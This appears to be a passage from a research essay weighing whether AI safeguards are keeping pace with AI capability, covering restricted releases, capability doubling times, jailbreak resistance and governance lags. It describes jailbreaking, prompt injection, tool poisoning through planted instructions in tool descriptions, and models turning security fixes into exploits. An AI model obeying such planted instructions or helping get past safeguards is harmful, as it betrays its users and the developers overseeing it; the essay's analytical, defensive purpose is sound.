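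A fix can also help attackers before it protects anybody. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Mozilla had published in Firefox's code but not yet sent to users. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 each. Mozilla could give attackers less time by sending out updates sooner. Once a capable open-weight model exists, counting fixes measures protection poorly unless the count also records when users received them.

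By late October, people in the industry were talking of a "Black October" after a run of critical disclosures. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, cites reports that emergency responders were strained, and takes this as a sign that the system was working because more people and money were going into repairs. That may be right, but responders would also be strained if the preparation had come too late. To tell which explanation is correct, researchers would need to know how many of the flaws attackers exploited that month had already been found and reported during the restricted period.

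### How long should the restriction last?

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) calculates the best length for a defenders-only period. In its model, a developer chooses how many weeks to withhold a new AI model from attackers, who meanwhile use the previous one. A defender races to patch software flaws before an attacker can exploit them. The defender must find a flaw, then build, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or work backwards from the patch once it is released.

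Each step has some chance of succeeding in a given week, and the average wait is 1 divided by that chance. For Mythos Preview, the estimated weekly chances are 31% for finding a flaw, 26% for building an exploit, 31% for building a patch and 37% for testing it. With a week for shipping, these give:

| | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Attacker with Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks |
| Defender with Mythos Preview | 10.2 weeks |
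| Attacker with the older Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks |

The defender's protection comes from having a better model than the attacker. If both sides get the new model at once, the attacker usually finishes about three weeks before the patch. An attacker with the old model usually finishes after the patch. Landolt and colleagues find that raising both sides' abilities together makes attacks more frequent and barely improves the defender's position.

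The developer also loses something for each week it waits, so it should extend the restriction only as long as the added protection from another week outweighs that loss. With two flaws, the best length was 24 weeks, and attacks occurred in 27% of rounds, compared with 34% under immediate public release. With one flaw, the best length was 12 weeks.

The 168 days depend on inputs that nobody has measured. Landolt and colleagues had no data on the cost of delay, so they tried a range of values and reported the result for one at which neither immediate release nor a permanent ban was best. A higher cost would shorten the period. GPT-5.1 estimated the weekly chances from benchmark results while playing the roles of five experts. When the researchers varied the chances within the range of the panel's disagreement, some period of restricted access was still best in 80–95% of cases. But five roles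 played by one AI model may share the same errors, so their disagreement probably understates the uncertainty.

The conversion from the model's rounds to calendar weeks uses an industry average for repair times, and nobody has checked it against a real release. The model also covers at most three flaws at a time, while Glasswing's partners found thousands. It assumes that public release gives attackers all of the new AI's capabilities, but Anthropic released Fable 5 with classifiers meant to prevent that.

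The model's most serious omission for planning a real release is competition. In the model, attackers stay one generation behind until the developer decides otherwise, so nobody else can publish comparable weights. Mythos Preview's partners had between 116 and 175 days before GLM-5.3 was available for download. Anthropic could have planned for 168 days of restricted access, and Z.ai's release could still have cut that period short.

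## Whether the gap is widening or narrowing

Whether safeguards are falling further behind depends on the length of the open-weight lag, how much more capable models become during it, and whether their safeguards get harder to beat, so a shorter lag alone doesn't show that they are. Researchers track the last two factors, but in units that can't be combined.

### Why subtraction doesn't work

Researchers usually measure capability by benchmark score or by the length of task a model can complete. They measure safeguards in hours of expert effort, in dollars or by the share of attacks that succeed. Suppose that over a year a model's task length rises from 4 hours to 16, and the time experts need to jailbreak it rises from 2 hours to 10. Subtracting jailbreak time from task length gives a gap of 2 hours at the start and 6 at the end, so the gap seems to have tripled. Dividing task length by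 jailbreak time gives ratios of 2 and 1.6, so the gap seems to have shrunk. Neither result means anything, because task length measures the difficulty of a job and jailbreak time measures an attacker's work.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a conceptual study of catastrophic risk, write the gap as a formula anyway:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

where C_AI is what AI systems can do that matters and C_control is the capacity of developers, governments and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, limit and interrupt them. They treat the formula as shorthand, because they have no common scale for its two terms. Rescaling two unrelated indices to run from 0 to 1 wouldn't create one. A single score could also hide one badly protected area behind improvements elsewhere.

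The direction of the gap doesn't determine whether safeguards are adequate. If the safeguards began with a comfortable margin, a widening gap can be safe for a while, and a gap can still be dangerous while it is narrowing.

### How fast capability doubles

A delay can be compared with the growth in capability over the same period, which is usually measured by the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR runs each model on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and security, and fits a curve of success against task length. A model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do everything a person does in two hours. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of roughly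 that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR (2026) gives a doubling time of about 7 months for its original data, which covered 2019 to 2025. The essay on attackers saving their jailbreaks uses 4.3 months for the more recent trend. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applies METR's method to hacking tasks and recalculates METR's own figures. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a similar study by Lyptus Research, which tested ten security professionals for comparison. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the method to another benchmark.

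| Estimate | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR, original software tasks | 2019 to 2025 | About 7 months |
| METR's data, recalculated by AISI | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months, or 4.0 with Mythos Preview |
| AISI, hacking, as of November 2025 | Not stated | 8 months |
| AISI, hacking, as of February 2026 | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus Research, hacking | Since 2019 | 9.8 months |
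| Lyptus Research, hacking | Since 2024 | 5.7 months |
| *WeirdML Time Horizons* | June 2023 to February 2026 | 4.8 months |

AISI's February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even that faster trend, but AISI couldn't tell whether they had started a new one because its tests were too easy by then. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even under a tight limit on how much text it could process.

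METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on its older task set. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

Capability growth may have sped up again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's November assessment of Anthropic. The assessment estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The comparison uses a combined benchmark score instead of task length. If task length sped up by the same factor, a doubling time of 4.3 months would fall to about 2.15 months.

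### How good a unit is a doubling?

Doublings are a useful unit only if each represents a similar increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside the 2 to 30 minute range, equal multiples add roughly the same difficulty. This makes doublings a better unit for current models, whose horizons are well above 30 minutes, than for models of a few years ago.

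The human timings are also a weak point, because METR had measured them for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that errors in the timings could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but changed doubling times by less than 10%. Converting a delay into doublings requires only the doubling time, so it avoids most of this uncertainty. The check couldn't rule out one bias that would arise if METR's stronger human testers had attempted the harder tasks.

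Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that benchmark tasks are much tidier than real work. Naam calculates that, at 80% reliability, horizons projected from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its internal work, and 41 times as long as those Google measured on its own. A constant ratio wouldn't affect the doubling time, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. If criminals' work is equally messy, a delay of a given length gives them less extra ability than the benchmark trend implies.

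### Delays counted in doublings

Dividing a delay by the doubling time of 4.3 months gives the delay in doublings. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, or 0.62 months, which is about 0.15 doublings. If the trend held, the tasks that the best models can complete would become about 11% longer in that time. In a two-month delay, or 0.47 doublings, they would become 38% longer.

| Delay | Doubling every 8 months | Every 4.3 months | Every 2.15 months |
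|---|---|---|---|
| 19 days | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| 2 months | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| 5 months | 0.63 | 1.16 | 2.33 |

If a developer always took two months to prepare its safeguards, its lag would be constant in months, but counted in doublings it would be nearly four times as long in the right-hand column as in the left. Jailbreak half-lives convert the same way. A half-life of three months is 0.38 doublings at the slow rate and 0.70 at the middle rate. At the middle rate, an attacker who saves a jailbreak for later therefore gets a stronger model for the same risk that the jailbreak stops working, even if the safeguards have not got worse.

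The choice of doubling time can even reverse a trend. AISI puts the open-weight lag for hacking at 4–7 months (midpoint 5.5), down from 6–10 months (midpoint 8) through most of 2025. Using AISI's estimate of the doubling time from each period (8 months, then 4.7), closed models' lead grew slightly, from 1.0 doubling to 1.2. But the newer estimate also covers 2025, and using it for both periods shows the lead shrinking from 1.7 doublings to 1.2. The second calculation is sounder because using the same estimate throughout keeps AISI's revision from looking like a real change in the lead.

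Averages also hide sudden jumps. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra came out 56 days apart, or 0.43 doublings at a doubling time of 4.3 months. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security than earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Sol never solved it, while Astra solved it in every completed run. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result measures ability alone. A safeguard delay of less than half a doubling can matter a great deal if a dangerous ability arrives during it.

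### Which abilities are protected today?

Researchers can also avoid conversion by fixing a standard, such as no universal jailbreak in ten hours of expert testing, and looking for the most capable model that meets it today.

Suppose a developer still hosts three models, which can complete tasks of 2, 4 and 8 hours. The first two pass the jailbreak test, but experts jailbreak the newest after six hours of testing. The best model that passes is the 4-hour one, which is one doubling behind the newest. A year later, the newest model can complete 64-hour tasks, and the best one that passes can complete 16-hour tasks. The lag has grown to two doublings, so the gap has widened, even if every model is harder to jailbreak than before. Testing time determines whether a model passes but isn't used to calculate the lag.

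For a fair result, experts have to retest the older models with current techniques.

Attackers can also use another company's model. An ability is therefore well protected only if every available model that has it meets the standard, which is hard to achieve with open-weight models because users can remove their safeguards. In December, AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 on three simulated networks, so for that kind of attack, no ability up to the level of Mythos 5 counts as protected. Safeguards can protect only the abilities that closed models have and open ones lack. Open models lag by about five months, so that gap is a little over one doubling.

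Within that narrow band, whether the gap is narrowing depends on the standard. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed FAR.AI's test against ready-made attacks in July. No system has met the stricter standard of resisting the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) own experts. AISI expects protection to get harder because the cost of building a model with any given ability has fallen quickly, and more developers will be able to offer that ability.

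### Do more capable models resist attacks better?

The UK AI Security Institute found little sign that smarter models are better at recognising attacks, which might have let safeguards keep up automatically. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a standard capability benchmark, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition it ran with the company Gray Swan. R² was 0.097, so differences in GPQA scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness. The trend was positive, as Davies points out, but far too weak to explain the large gains in some systems.

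The institute concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money developers put into building, testing and deploying them. That fits the wide differences it found between companies' recent models. But the GPQA comparison doesn't include spending or staff numbers, so it is better evidence against the idea that safeguards improve automatically with capability than for the idea that investment improves them. Because it compares models with one another, it also can't show whether safeguards as a whole are improving over time.

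*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of threats from generative AI, cites a benchmark in which resistance to harmful requests was similar within a family of models but varied greatly between families. Resistance also depended more on training than on model size. These results support the institute's view.

More capable models were more vulnerable to prompt injection, with a correlation of 0.64 (R² of about 0.41). A model that follows instructions better may also follow an attacker's instructions better. Zhang and colleagues note that this pattern doesn't hold on standard safety benchmarks. Rising capability could therefore widen the gap for agents that read outside material while making little difference to a chatbot's refusals.

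If investment matters most, progress can also stop. A company that cuts its safeguards team, or decides to protect only its most expensive model, could fall further behind even if attackers become no more skilled.

### The 40-fold improvement

The best-known evidence that safeguards are catching up comes from two systems released six months apart. Experts needed 10 minutes to get biological help from the earlier one and more than seven hours to get it from the later one. Seven hours is 42 times 10 minutes, or 5.4 doublings. If this were a steady trend, the time would double about every five weeks and pass 12,000 hours after another year.

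Nothing published since comes close. AISI's experts typically needed only hours to jailbreak GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Those results don't show that progress stopped, because they concern hacking, while the first pair concerned biology. A chart of all the figures would show a sharp rise followed by a plateau, but both would be artefacts of the switch from biology to hacking.

Whether the gap is widening or narrowing also depends on which developer is measured. In this invented example, experts jailbreak every company's model in 10 minutes in the first year.

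| Measure | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A (best) | 10 minutes | 7 hours | 42-fold |
| Developer B (median) | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 3-fold |
| Developer C (worst) | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | None |
| Mean of the three | 10 minutes | 2 hours 33 minutes | 15-fold |

All four rows are accurate, though the mean describes none of the companies. Which row matters depends on what the attacker wants to do. An attacker running a scam that any model could help with can use C, so nothing has improved in that case. If only A's model can carry out the attack, the relevant lag is A's seven hours. Weighting each company by its number of users would be reasonable for estimating casual misuse by people who don't bother to switch.

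FAR.AI's results for Grok 4.5 and Fable 5 showed that real developers differ at least as much. The evidence supports a narrowing gap for biological misuse on the best-defended closed models, but not for people who can get what they need from a weaker model.

### Lags in control and governance

Sienicki and Sienicki also describe a "control lag", which exists when the interval between important changes to AI systems is shorter than the time needed to assess each change and respond adequately. This is easier to use than their gap formula because it compares two lengths of time.

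OpenAI released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Astra at intervals of 77 and 56 days. A company with that release schedule and Anthropic's estimated repair times would keep up if each new model needed only a classifier adjustment (often 1–10 days), but might not if it needed a redesign (weeks to months). Even if a redesign were needed, as Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge, the old safeguards might cover the new model, or the company could postpone the release.

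Governments take longer to introduce safeguards. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic launched the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools and data, in November 2024 without authentication (checking who is connecting). The first government framework for AI agents came 14 months later, in January 2026, from Singapore's media and technology regulator. Zhang and colleagues count a lag of four to seven years for three older technologies.

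Those figures use different start and stop events. For SQL injection, an attack on website databases, the count runs from its first description in 1998 to a 2004 list of major risks from OWASP, a non-profit security organisation. For smartphones, it runs from the iPhone's launch in 2007 to another OWASP list in 2014. For connected household devices, it starts with a major attack in 2016.

OWASP's list for AI agents allows a fairer comparison. It was published in December 2025, 13 months after MCP's launch and 8 months after researchers disclosed a new attack on MCP tools. The equivalent lags were seven years from launch for phones and six years from disclosure for SQL injection. The response to agents was much faster by both measures, but a few hand-picked cases can't establish a general trend.

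Zhang and colleagues argue that the shorter gap, 14 months, may still do more harm because AI is spreading and improving faster. MCP had more than 10,000 public servers by December 2025. Task length grows almost tenfold in 14 months if it doubles every 4.3 months. The argument is plausible, but they don't measure the harm done during the gap.

A published framework is also a weak marker for the end of the lag, since it doesn't show that any tool became safer. MCP's designers added authentication after four months, a month before researchers disclosed tool poisoning, in which an attacker plants instructions in a tool's description. Checking who is connecting doesn't remove that weakness. In an August 2025 benchmark, such attacks still worked 72.8% of the time on OpenAI's o1-mini. The lag was four months if measured to the first defence, but the timeline has no end date for tool poisoning itself.

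### Forecasts and a proposed wait

Predictions about safeguards tend to be much vaguer than predictions about capability. The attacker-timing essay predicts that safeguards at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic will keep improving as companies take security more seriously, and that skilled attackers who currently ignore AI will join in once models become useful enough to them. Davies expects attacks to become more complex and thinks defenders are "a long way from cracking it". Both views are reasonable, but neither includes a number or date that could be used to test it.

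A testable forecast would give, for example, the probability that AISI's experts will need more than 40 hours to find a universal jailbreak of the best-defended public model in December 2027. It would have to name the domain and the testers' level of access. If investment drives robustness, extrapolating from past results would not be enough, and the forecaster would also have to predict how much companies will invest.

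Waiting periods are a way to protect against an uncertain forecast. In November 2026, Dario Amodei proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. That is 0.46 to 0.69 doublings at a doubling time of 4.3 months, or 0.92 to 1.38 if progress is now twice as fast. At the faster pace, developers would forgo more capability during the wait, while human testers would have the same number of working days.

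Some of the intervals that companies and evaluators have recorded would fit within such a wait, and some would not.

| Recorded interval | Days | Within 60 days? | Within 90 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest dated report of Amazon's finding to Fable 5's return | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Private firms' access to GPT-5.6 before launch | 36 | Yes | Yes |
| Mythos Preview's restricted release to Fable 5's public release | 63 | No | Yes |
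| Earliest of the first three break-ins to its discovery | 85–114 | No | Possibly |
| Date of the Anthropic models METR assessed to its published disagreement over a warning threshold | 113 | No | No |
| January break-in to its discovery | 182–242 | No | No |

The top three rows concern protection against malicious users, whereas Amodei's wait concerns a model's use inside the company that built it. The bottom three rows are closer to that risk, and they are the ones that mostly don't fit. However, Anthropic found the first three break-ins within a day of starting to look, so a 60-day wait could have been long enough to catch a similar failure if the search had started on the first day.
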